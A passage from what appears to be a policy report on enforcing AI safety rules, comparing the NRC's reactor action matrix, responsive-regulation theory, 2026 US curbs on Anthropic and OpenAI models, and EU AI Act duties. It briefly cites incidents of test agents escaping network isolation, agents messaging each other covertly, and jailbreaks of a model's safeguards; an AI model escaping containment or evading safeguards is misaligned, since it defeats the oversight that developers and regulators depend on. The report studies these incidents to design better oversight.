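Early reports are less accurate. If a developer checks a separate figure every week, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 49% chance of at least one false alarm in a 13-week quarter. Lowering the weekly chance to 0.4% would bring the quarterly chance back to 5%, but then only large changes would set off the alarm. Early reports are therefore best for detecting sudden failures, and the quarterly figure is still necessary for detecting slow ones. When an indicator is clearly going to cross a threshold,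 NRC staff may start planning an inspection, but the plant does not change column until the final figures are in.

Provisional ratings would give findings a colour sooner, but their main drawback would be unfairness to developers. In the example given earlier, an estimate in the White band that could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way had a 30% chance of really being Green. If each such rating delayed a launch at a cost of $50 million, the developer would lose an average of $15 million per rating because some should have been Green, and correcting the rating later would not undo the delay. A provisional colour should therefore lead to an inspection rather than a delay.

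A wrong rating does more harm if it is public. In ARI's scenario, the developer gets a findings letter, has seven days to respond, and settles the dispute privately. This protects the developer, but outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator was too lenient. Publishing the provisional rating with the developer's reply, after the same seven days, would be fairer to both the developer and the public.

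Interim restrictions are for cases where waiting is dangerous. After the 20 October escape, the regulator could bar Larkfield from running test agents on any machine with a network connection while inspectors checked the isolation. The NRC can similarly issue orders to a plant in Column 4 before the big inspection ends, and it can inspect a few samples early to decide whether the plant should keep running.

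Some restrictions would turn out to be unnecessary. To limit the damage, each should cover only the activity that failed and should expire after, say, 14 days unless the regulator renews it with written reasons. A company could then benefit from stalling the inspectors, so the regulator should be able to extend the restriction for as long as the company withholds logs or access.

Under ARI's proposal, a developer must halt internal use of its model, without any order, once the model crosses a threshold in the developer's own published framework. This is quick and hard to challenge in court, but it gives companies a reason to write lenient thresholds. The approach therefore depends on the regulator reviewing the framework before it takes effect, which ARI also proposes.

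Testing before deployment avoids the quarterly timetable. ARI has the developer give 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and officials have 30 days to test it. If they find nothing, the developer may go ahead, although a lack of findings could mean that the testers were slow. Forty-five days is almost as long as the median model stays in first place, so requiring it of every developer would be a heavy burden. The response table could set the notice period according to a company's record, with perhaps 20 days in Column 1 and the full 45 from Column 3 upwards.

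## The theory of escalating enforcement

A notice period that lengthens as a company's record worsens gives the company a reason to behave well before anyone punishes it. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite built a general theory of enforcement on this idea in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They were trying to settle an old argument over whether companies obey the law only under threat or whether persuasion is usually enough. They proposed that a regulator should begin with persuasion, turn to sanctions when persuasion fails, and go back to persuasion once the company complies.

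### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as a pyramid, with the mildest and most common at the bottom. In their example, the regulator first tries to persuade the company, then sends a warning letter, imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it.

They had practical reasons for starting at the bottom. Punishment is expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment also leads companies to look for loopholes, which the regulator then has to close with more rules, and it offends managers who meant to comply. Braithwaite found over years of observing inspections that nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements even where the inspectors never prosecuted anyone.

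Persuasion alone fails with companies that exploit it. Chester Bowles, drawing on his experience of American price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat of enforcement against the 5% was credible.

The sanctions at the top of the pyramid supply that threat. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe the final sanction, the less often the regulator will need it. Braithwaite's earlier research on 96 Australian agencies found that some had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. The data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others.

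A severe sanction is of little use by itself. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, the station knows that the regulator will not do so over a minor offence. The regulator also needs enough milder sanctions to respond credibly to each level of misconduct.

A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, the government moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and a public body approves and enforces them. The next level is government rules with discretionary punishment, and the top level is rules with automatic punishment. California's requirement that large AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it is close to enforced self-regulation, except that no public body approves the framework.

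### The game between a firm and its regulator

Ayres and Braithwaite took the mathematics from the political scientist John Scholz, who modelled a factory that emits sulphur and the agency that regulates it. The agency can be flexible, overlooking technical violations while the factory cuts pollution in its own way, or it can enforce every rule. The factory can make a real effort or evade. The table gives the pollution removed and the cost to the factory for each combination of choices.

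| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Factory makes an effort | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Factory evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

If the factory and the agency meet only once, evading saves the factory $1 million whatever the agency does, and strict enforcement removes 25 more tons whatever the factory does. So the factory evades and the agency enforces strictly, which removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

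Repeated meetings can change the result. Suppose the agency plays tit-for-tat. It starts flexible, then copies the factory's previous move in each later round. Let δ be what a dollar in the next round is worth to the factory today. δ combines the ordinary discount for waiting with the factory's estimate of the chance that there will be another round.

Always making an effort costs the factory 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2 ÷ (1 − δ) million dollars. Always evading costs $1 million in the first round and $3 million in every later one, or 1 + 3δ ÷ (1 − δ) million dollars in total. Effort is cheaper when δ is above ½. The threshold is the same for a factory that evades once and then complies again, because it saves $1 million now and pays an extra $2 million in the next round.

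A factory that discounts the next round's money by 5% and expects another round with 80% probability has a δ of 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, so it complies. If it thinks the agency has only a 50% chance of keeping its powers, δ falls to 0.475 and evading becomes more profitable than complying. A regulator therefore deters less when firms doubt that it will keep its powers after the next election.

Speed matters too. If the agency takes *k* rounds to notice evasion and respond, the factory complies only when δᵏ is at least ½.

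| Rounds before the agency responds | Lowest δ at which the factory complies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

The factory with a δ of 0.76 would comply if the agency responded within two rounds but not if it took three. The NRC's limit for giving a finding its final colour is 255 days, which is nearly three rounds for a regulator that deals with developers every quarter. An AI regulator that rated findings that slowly could lose much of its influence over developers.

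If a company gains enough by evading once, tit-for-tat fails however much the company cares about the future. Suppose evading once is worth $5 million because the company can launch before a rival, while one round of strict enforcement costs it only $2 million extra. With a δ of 0.9, the regulator would have to keep up strict enforcement for four rounds to deter the company, or use a sanction that cost it at least an extra $5.6 million in the next round. This is the best mathematical argument for a pyramid with several levels, because tit-for-tat has only one punishment.

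The regulator may also mistake honest effort for evasion. If it does so in 5% of quarters, a company that always complies has a 19% chance of at least one undeserved punishment in a year. If the company retaliates by doing only the legal minimum, the two may keep punishing each other. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend plenty of warning and time to comply before each escalation. This reduces such mistakes but also slows the response that deterrence depends on.

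### Objections and replies

Enforcement is seldom this simple in practice. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) drew on fifty interviews at Britain's environment department, whose work ranged from pesticides to fishing. Fishing quotas there relied heavily on boats reporting their own catches. Under-reporting was extensive, and nobody could determine how many offences went undetected. A regulator cannot punish evasion it does not detect, and AI regulators would have the same problem with incidents inside a company.

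Companies may also receive mixed signals from different regulators. Three authorities shared enforcement of Britain's cattle identification rules, and a farmer who hears different demands from each may not know which one's response to expect. A frontier developer could hear from the European Commission's AI Office, California, New York, and federal officials running voluntary schemes. If one praises a disclosure and another fines the company for what it disclosed, the company learns little about how to earn better treatment.

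The most important objection for AI is that the pyramid gives too little weight to how serious an offence or risk is. Baldwin and Black argue that a regulator controlling potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the upper levels. They also cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who criticises the pyramid as unfair because sanctions depend on how cooperative a company is rather than how serious its offence is. A cooperative company that does widespread harm may be treated gently, while a stubborn one is punished severely for something minor.

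A regulator may also lack the staff, evidence or political support to escalate, and courts may impose fines too low to deter violations. Corporate behaviour may depend more on competition or industry culture than on the regulator's actions.

As a remedy, Baldwin and Black propose that regulators look beyond compliance and consider how a company thinks and operates, the institutions around the regulator, how different enforcement tools interact, whether the scheme is working, and how all of this is changing. The advice is sensible but demanding for an agency that is already short of staff, and Baldwin and Black acknowledge the concern that it may be too much to put into practice.

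Ayres and Braithwaite had already accepted that motives vary within a firm and saw some advantage in it. In coal mines and nursing homes, safety managers would privately tell an inspector about a problem that head office had refused to pay to fix. A friendly inspector was more likely to get such tips, and the threat of sanctions gave the managers an argument to use with their bosses. A safety team at an AI developer could use a regulator in the same way.

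Braithwaite later changed the theory to meet other objections. Baldwin and Black report that he kept negotiation as the starting point but let the next step depend on the company. Well-meaning firms would get more negotiation, calculating ones would face deterrence, and incompetent or irrational ones could lose their licences. For regulators too weak to act alone, Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* describes a "pyramid of networked escalation", in which the regulator brings in more allies as it increases pressure on the company. In AI, these allies might include cloud providers, insurers and large customers.

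The changes make the theory more realistic but harder to test. Ayres and Braithwaite had always described responsiveness as an attitude and declined to prescribe a single best pyramid. If almost any mix of persuasion and punishment can count as responsive, few results could prove the theory wrong. Sorting companies by motive also requires the regulator to judge character, which is difficult when a company's managers disagree with each other.

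### What happened when researchers tested it

In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) separated two versions of the theory. In the tit-for-tat version, the regulator matches its toughness to the firm's conduct. The other version draws on restorative justice, which emphasises respectful discussion and repairing the harm. Nielsen and Parker then measured how businesses perceived a regulator's reactions, and the counter-reactions that followed, throughout investigation and enforcement.

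| Version | Expected effect on behaviour | Expected effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A small amount of evidence | Not found |
| Restorative justice | Not found | Clearer evidence |

They also found little sign that regulators were playing tit-for-tat. That limits what we can learn from the first row, because the effect of a rarely used strategy is hard to measure. But it is a problem for the theory as practical advice, since regulators may find the strategy too difficult to carry out.

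Firms' perceptions of enforcement are reasonable to measure because a threat works only if the firm notices it. But a firm that already resented the regulator might describe the same treatment as harsher than another firm would, so its resentment would have shaped its answer about enforcement.

In related work on the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, Parker and Nielsen found more support for the theory. Businesses that saw the commission as a threat managed compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair also had better attitudes, but they were a minority. Braithwaite also cites a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime as evidence that the approach works. We can't infer from this evidence how a company would behave if a launch worth billions were at stake.

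### Performance or attitude

The NRC's action matrix is shaped roughly like the pyramid. Nearly all reactors are at the bottom, shutdown is at the top, and plants that fix their problems can move back down.

But the matrix responds mainly to performance, while the pyramid responds to the company's attitude. Two contrasting companies would get very different treatment.

| Company | Enforcement pyramid | Action matrix |
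|---|---|---|
| Has a serious failure, reports it at once and cooperates | Persuasion | A higher column, with a larger inspection |
| Has a minor fault and refuses to fix it | A warning, then sanctions | No change of column |

Outside the matrix, the NRC could still take enforcement action against the second company. A few of the matrix's own rules also depend on attitude, such as the milder treatment of White findings that operators identify themselves.

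For AI, performance is a better starting point than cooperation. A company with good lawyers can easily appear cooperative, and an escaped agent does the same damage however its developer treats inspectors. An AI regulator could base its first response on the seriousness of a finding, then make it harsher or milder depending on the developer's later conduct. A developer with a Yellow finding would get an outside inspection even if it cooperated. If it then withheld its logs, it would face binding commitments, and if inspectors confirmed the repair, it would return to routine reporting. This would meet the objection about grave violations and still reward cooperation.

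### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Some features of frontier AI suit the theory well. The field has few developers, so a regulator could get to know each one and remember how it behaved. Quarterly reports and frequent model releases would bring the two into regular contact. Ayres and Braithwaite also consider persuasion especially important in industries where technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

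Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reach a compatible conclusion about the rules themselves. They recommend starting mostly with broad principles and close oversight, because the risks are poorly understood and developers are best placed to improve safety practices, and then probably moving towards specific rules. However, they assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information. A company and a regulator are more likely to disagree honestly about a broad duty to be "safe" than about a specific rule, and the regulator could punish a company that thought it was complying. Regulators should therefore not rely on principles alone once they start to impose sanctions.

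Having only a few firms also has a drawback. With eight developers, a single holdout would be an eighth of the industry, well above Bowles's 5%, and might own the leading model. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, also warns that firms tend to game regulators, and considers punishment more useful than reward. A shorter notice period for companies with good records could encourage such gaming, so inspectors would have to check that the records were accurate.

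The sanctions now available are weak or awkward to use. California's fines are too small to outweigh the gain from an early launch. The European Union has stronger powers, but making a company withdraw a widely used model could provoke a political fight. A developer might conclude, as the television station did, that the regulator would never order a withdrawal.

Competition between developers makes evasion more tempting. The factory in the game has no rivals, but an AI developer that pauses to repair a safeguard may lose customers, staff and investment to one that does not. A regulator can reduce this disadvantage by imposing the same requirement on every developer. If a foreign rival is beyond the regulator's reach, however, the others still have a reason to evade the requirement and to lobby for weaker enforcement.

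In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar ladder by examining seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewing experts from government and industry. Under their strictest option, Congress would make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models. The regulator could require a plan to correct failures, impose graduated penalties, suspend operations and publicise non-compliance. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to achieve the most security but also to burden companies the most.

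Their lighter options are security requirements for developers that sell to the federal government, certification run by the industry, and voluntary cooperation. They present these as alternatives and recommend choosing mainly by how serious the risk is and whether market incentives are enough to control it. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's industry pyramid, the government would instead use them in sequence. It could let developers run a certification scheme and announce that compulsory standards would follow if, say, any developer failed an outside security test twice. That threat could strengthen the scheme, which Mitch and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to join. The threat would be more credible if Congress had already passed the compulsory standards but not yet put them into effect, because companies would otherwise have good reason to doubt that a new law would come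 in time.

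## Fixed escalation rules or the regulator's judgment

A threat is also more credible if the regulator has said in advance when it will carry it out. Predetermined escalation does this by fixing the response to each result. The alternative is to give officials broad powers and let them choose a response once they know the facts.

### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules let companies plan ahead and let the public check whether the regulator followed them. Two developers with the same result get the same response, regardless of which one officials prefer.

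Fixed rules also help a regulator under pressure, because officials must then justify failing to act, rather than having to justify delaying a popular product.

An invented example shows how much the pressure matters. Suppose 200 results cross a threshold for delaying a launch, of which 160 reflect a serious problem and 40 are false alarms. A fixed rule delays all 200 launches. Officials who study each case judge nine in ten correctly, but under pressure they drop a quarter of the delays they would otherwise impose.

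| Approach | Serious problems without a delay | Undeserved delays | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Judgment without pressure | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Judgment under pressure | 52 | 3 | 55 |

If officials give way in a share *p* of cases, they make 20 + 140*p* errors, so judgment produces fewer errors than the rule only when *p* is below one in seven. If missing a serious problem is twice as harmful as an undeserved delay, judgment is better only when *p* is below about 1.4%. The rule's mistakes harm companies, while most of the harm from officials giving way falls on the public.

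### The case for judgment

The example counts only problems that cross a threshold. A fixed rule does nothing about a danger nobody foresaw, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, few regulators would have thought to set a threshold for messages between test agents that were supposed to work separately.

Companies also learn the thresholds and can work around them. Reactor operators can keep a power reduction out of their figures by waiting 72 hours to make it, and an AI developer that must monitor 95% of agent-hours could leave its riskiest work in the unmonitored 5%. An inspector with discretion can ask what work that 5% includes.

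Fixed rules also become outdated. The next model may be released before regulators can formally replace an old threshold, whereas officials with discretion can simply stop relying on the old test.

### How often the NRC departs from its table

The NRC allows for such cases by letting its staff depart from the action matrix and do more or less than the plant's column requires. Under the NRC's May 2026 manual, the regional office writes a memo that sets out the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the proposed alternative and the reasons for it. The head of the reactor office has to agree, and the agency's top executive, the Executive Director for Operations, has to approve. The Executive Director then informs the commissioners, and the NRC publishes the memo after telling the operator.

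The NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* lists 23 departures up to March 2021, about one a year across roughly 100 reactors. The latest dates from February 2015. Judging by the NRC's descriptions, 17 made oversight stricter and six made it milder or postponed a stricter response. Some renewed earlier departures, and the Indian Point plant in New York accounts for six of the 23.

Many of the stricter ones dealt with problems that the matrix did not capture well, including contaminated groundwater at Indian Point and Vermont Yankee, deteriorating concrete at Seabrook, inattentive guards at Peach Bottom, and doubts about whether workers at Salem and Hope Creek felt free to raise safety concerns. This is good evidence for the argument from unforeseen risks, since reactors are much better understood than AI models and the NRC still needed room to handle unexpected problems.

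The Waterford 3 reactor in Louisiana is the opposite case. In July 2006 it had a Red indicator for the availability of its high-pressure injection system, which pumps water into the reactor during an accident, and a Yellow one for the system that removes leftover heat. The matrix put the plant in Column 4, which requires the NRC's broadest supplemental inspection. The NRC instead took only the actions for Column 1, because it judged that the actual risk was closer to Green and did not justify such a large inspection. A rule without exceptions would have wasted inspectors' time, but outsiders had to rely on the NRC's own evaluation of the risk.

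Departures from the rules can also improve them. Several times, the NRC needed special permission to keep a close watch on plants that had just recovered from serious trouble, including Cooper in 2004 and Davis-Besse in 2005. It then wrote this extra oversight into its manual, so later cases did not need an exception. The manual now requires staff to record the causes of each departure and recommend any change to the rules.

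The 2026 edition adds that a departure should change the NRC's response but not the plant's column. In 2015 the NRC had placed the Monticello plant in Column 2, although its results called for Column 4. The new rule is better because it lets the public see the original rating next to the milder response, and an AI regulator should adopt it.

### Judgment where the stakes are highest

Most of the NRC's discretion lies at the severe end of the table. In Columns 2 and 3, the colours trigger a supplemental inspection. In Column 4, the NRC must also issue a letter recording the operator's commitments, but its staff only have to consider the other regulatory actions, such as a demand for information or an order to shut down. The NRC can place a plant in Column 5 if it loses confidence in the operator, but not on the number of Reds alone.

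The manual also says that nothing in it restricts the actions the NRC may take under the Atomic Energy Act. The table therefore guides the staff without limiting the agency's legal powers.

The table protects a regulator least when it is considering a shutdown, which is when the pressure on it is greatest. The NRC has a reasonable excuse for this, since its staff tried to write objective criteria for Column 5 and could not. An AI regulator would find the task harder, but it could at least commit to deciding by a deadline and publishing its reasons.

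### The argument for supervising developers

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* argues for more discretion than the action matrix allows. Wills wrote the essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, though the views are his own. His model is bank supervision, in which officials have wide access to a company's information and the authority to act on what they learn.

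The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computation, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. At first they might mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a launch, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

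Wills's main reason is that many of the worst risks are still speculative, so strict rules could burden companies without making anyone safer. Supervision would let the government build expertise and watch for warning signs, including in models that developers use only internally, and then tighten oversight if the risks proved real. Companies would also have a reason to cooperate, because openness could earn them lighter treatment.

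He accepts that supervisors may act arbitrarily, become too deferential to an industry that pays far better than the government, or gradually expand their powers. Companies may not know how to comply, overzealous officials may block useful products, and a regulator that holds developers' secrets is a target for hackers. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, supports using supervision only if it can achieve the goal, no other approach can, and the goal matters more than the dangers of discretion.

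Wills argues that frontier AI meets these conditions. The first is the hardest to establish, because a regulator could adopt the information powers he proposes without all of the discretion over sanctions. Inspectors who can ask for any document must judge which ones to request, but that doesn't mean they need the same freedom in deciding whether to stop a launch. He lists nuclear power among the industries with well-established supervision, and the NRC combines wide access to plants with a published table.

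### Did federal officials block models without criteria?

In 2026, critics gained a US example of discretion without fixed escalation rules. In August, ARI complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law, that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI gave no examples, but press reports from June and July allow a partial check of its claim.

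| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | President Trump signs an order for federal vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before release, with voluntary participation |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department forbids Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again |
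| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, at the government's request |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that officials are taking control of who gets access to future models |

The complaint about criteria is well supported for June. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited export-control laws and threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Two weeks later, the government had still not finished the framework for its voluntary vetting, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

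Anthropic believed that the government had acted because somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the response disproportionate and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new models across the industry. This argument has some support, since expert testers have found jailbreaks in other leading models too. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a different explanation from an unnamed senior official, who said that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

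A loss of trust can be a legitimate reason to act, and Column 5 of the NRC's matrix relies on something similar. But the NRC publishes examples of what would make it lose confidence, and it meets with the operator to discuss what must change before a restart. Anthropic, by contrast, had to infer the reason for an order that applied "until further notice".

ARI's wording, "regularly preventing" releases, is too strong for what happened in June. The order to Anthropic covered two models it had already launched, and the request to OpenAI narrowed a release without stopping it. The wording would fit better if officials went on to control access to later models, as two people told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

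The White House denied approving releases. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* gives a fuller version of the denial, in which an official says that cooperation is voluntary and companies decide the timing and extent of their releases. This account is hard to reconcile with the binding order to Anthropic, or with OpenAI's statement that only customers approved by the administration could use its model. A government that chooses the customers has a large say in the release, even if it never formally approves the model.

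The officials may have been right about the danger, and they may have had good evidence that they could not publish. But other developers could not tell from the order what to avoid, and the public had no way to know whether the government would treat a company it favored the same way.

### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

Developers have tried setting predetermined escalation rules for themselves. In an "if-then" commitment, a company promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified level of capability, or else to stop. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards.

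In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and the others continue, the lead may pass to a less careful developer, and the public may be no safer. But a promise to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition was the most predictable of those reasons. The new condition also leaves Anthropic to judge the size of its own lead.

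A rule can't bind a company that is free to rewrite it. ARI calls this "the instability currently at the heart of self-regulation" and proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards that never fall below the previous level of safety. Because the standards would apply to every covered developer, a company that paused would have less reason to fear its domestic rivals. However, the regulator might struggle to remove a requirement that proved useless, because it would first have to show that removing it would not reduce safety margins.

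### Moving from principles to rules

The choice between rules and judgment depends partly on timing. Schuett and colleagues favour starting with broad principles and moving towards specific rules at different speeds for different requirements. Some requirements could be specific rules from the start. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they can encourage box-ticking.

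Their advice assumes that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. They say a more rule-based approach might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong. The June order provides mixed evidence for the second assumption. Anthropic survived it, but all users of the two models lost access overnight.

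Schuett and colleagues mainly discuss how specific a company's duties should be. How far the regulator commits to a particular response is a separate choice. A law could set a broad principle, such as requiring developers to keep dangerous models "secure", and still require an inspection within ten days of every theft of weights. This combination suits the early years of AI regulation, when the best safeguards are still unknown but people can agree that certain events need investigation.

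The NRC's record suggests how rules could develop from there. Officials deal with an unexpected case, publish their reasons, and write a rule if similar cases keep appearing. Without the published reasons, later officials and companies can't learn from the decision.

### Designs in between

Three mixed designs would keep some of the predictability of fixed rules and some of the flexibility of judgment.

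| Design | Errors it reduces | Errors it may cause |
|---|---|---|
| A default response, with written reasons for any departure | Undeserved sanctions; quiet favours | Exceptions that become routine |
| Restrictions that expire | Restrictions that outlast their purpose | Restrictions that end while the danger remains |
| Compulsory investigation, optional sanction | Ignored warnings; undeserved sanctions | Wasted inspections; confirmed problems with no consequences |

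The NRC's procedure for departures follows the first design. It works because departures are rare and the agency's top management must approve them. At Indian Point, however, the NRC renewed its special oversight three years in a row because the plant had not met the conditions for ending it. The renewals may have been justified, but over four years the exception became a separate rule for one company.

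Under ARI's blueprint, the whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An emergency order to halt a developer's work would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

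Under this rule, the order to Anthropic would have lapsed on 15 June unless the government had gone to court and given its reasons. The first partial relief actually came on 26 June. But with such a short deadline, officials may not yet have the evidence. Even METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion left important questions open. A court that demanded firm proof within a week might allow a dangerous model to be released.

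Compulsory investigation is the least burdensome protection against a regulator that ignores problems. In the example of 200 results, it would lead to 40 inspections that found no serious problem, which would be much less harmful than 40 undeserved delays. ARI's version is weaker because an incident report or a whistleblower's complaint can trigger a special examination but doesn't require one. An AI regulator should make the examination automatic for a short list of events, such as the theft of weights or the escape of test agents. It would still need a deadline for deciding what to do with the results, or an inspection could become a substitute for action.

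The three designs can work together. The process would start with an automatic investigation. If inspectors confirmed a serious problem, a default restriction would apply, and it would expire unless the regulator renewed it and gave reasons. Officials could choose a stricter or more lenient response than the default.

Departures from the table need closer scrutiny when they are lenient than when they are harsh. A company that thinks a sanction is too harsh can appeal or go to court, but usually nobody can appeal when the regulator lets a company off. The head of an AI regulator should therefore have to sign every decision to do less than the table requires and publish the reasons within days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

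## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The European Union relies mostly on judgment rather than fixed rules. Under its AI Act, the European Commission decides case by case whether to use powers that range from requesting documents to recalling a model. The Commission's AI Office has held these powers since 2 August 2026.

### Which models the Act covers

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from the special capabilities of these models and significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* contains the full legal definition.

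*Article 51*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, provides two ways for a model to enter this category. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can judge with indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

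A common approximation of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵). The European Commission estimates that training a model on this scale costs tens of millions of euros.

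A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria it considers when designating a model for equivalent capabilities or impact, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the criteria. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

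Like the requirement for a reactor licence, the threshold determines who has to follow the rules but does not measure how well they comply. It is easier to change than most laws, because Article 51 lets the European Commission amend the thresholds, benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. By May 2026 the Commission was already reviewing the 10²⁵ figure.

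### Four duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* gives developers of these models four main duties:

1. Test the model, including by attacking it, with methods "reflecting the state of the art".
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that come from developing the model.
3. Keep records of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its hardware against theft and cyberattack.

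These are broad principles, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds the detail. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. The duties apply to developers whether or not they follow it, but a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55*.

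The code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it writes a framework that divides each systemic risk into tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, set in advance and based on what the model can do. The developer also writes acceptance criteria, which state when it considers a risk low enough to go ahead. It should release the model only if every systemic risk meets them.

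The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes four steps in the assessment before release. The developer compares each risk with its tiers, works out how much the safeguards reduce it, adds a safety margin, and checks the result against the acceptance criteria. The margin allows for gaps in the tests and the chance that someone will get around the safeguards.

According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must also send the AI Office a model report before putting a model on the market and assess their framework at least every 12 months. For reporting serious incidents, the code specifies "without undue delay" as deadlines of two to fifteen days.

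### One risk tier, from definition to release

For example, a developer worried about cyberattacks might decide that a model reaches tier 2 if, with its safeguards off, it breaks into a simulated company network in at least 50% of attempts. The developer's acceptance criterion could then be that no more than 1% of harmful requests get past a tier 2 model's safeguards.

The developer's new model succeeds in 16 of 40 attempts, or 40%. Without a safety margin, it would stay in tier 1. But in a test of 40 attempts, a model whose true success rate is exactly 50% would score below 50% about 44% of the time by chance. The developer therefore treats any score of 35% or more as tier 2. A model with a true rate of 50% would score below 35% only about 2% of the time.

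So the new model counts as tier 2. Testers send it 1,000 harmful requests, and eight get past the safeguards, a rate of 0.8%. The developer doubles this figure because attackers will probably find methods that its testers missed. The result, 1.6%, is above the 1% limit, so the developer should hold the model back. It strengthens the safeguards and tests again. This time three requests get through, or 0.6% after doubling. The developer can now send its model report to the AI Office and release the model.

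A rival might set tier 2 at 60% with a margin of ten percentage points. The same model, scoring 40%, would then be in tier 1 and could go on sale without the repair. Both developers would have followed their own frameworks. CSET points out that setting the criteria in advance stops a developer from relaxing them just before a release, but not from writing lenient ones to begin with. The NRC sets the White line for every plant, so a reactor operator can't choose a lenient one.

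The code pairs capabilities with safeguards much as Campos and colleagues do, but it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

### From a question to a recall

If a developer breaks its framework, or writes a weak one, the Commission can respond with the following powers.

| Step | What can lead to it | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | A majority vote of the scientific panel | Use the powers below, or designate the model |
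| Information request (Article 91) | A need to check compliance, or a justified request from the panel | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient answers, or a need to investigate systemic risk | Examine the model, including its source code |
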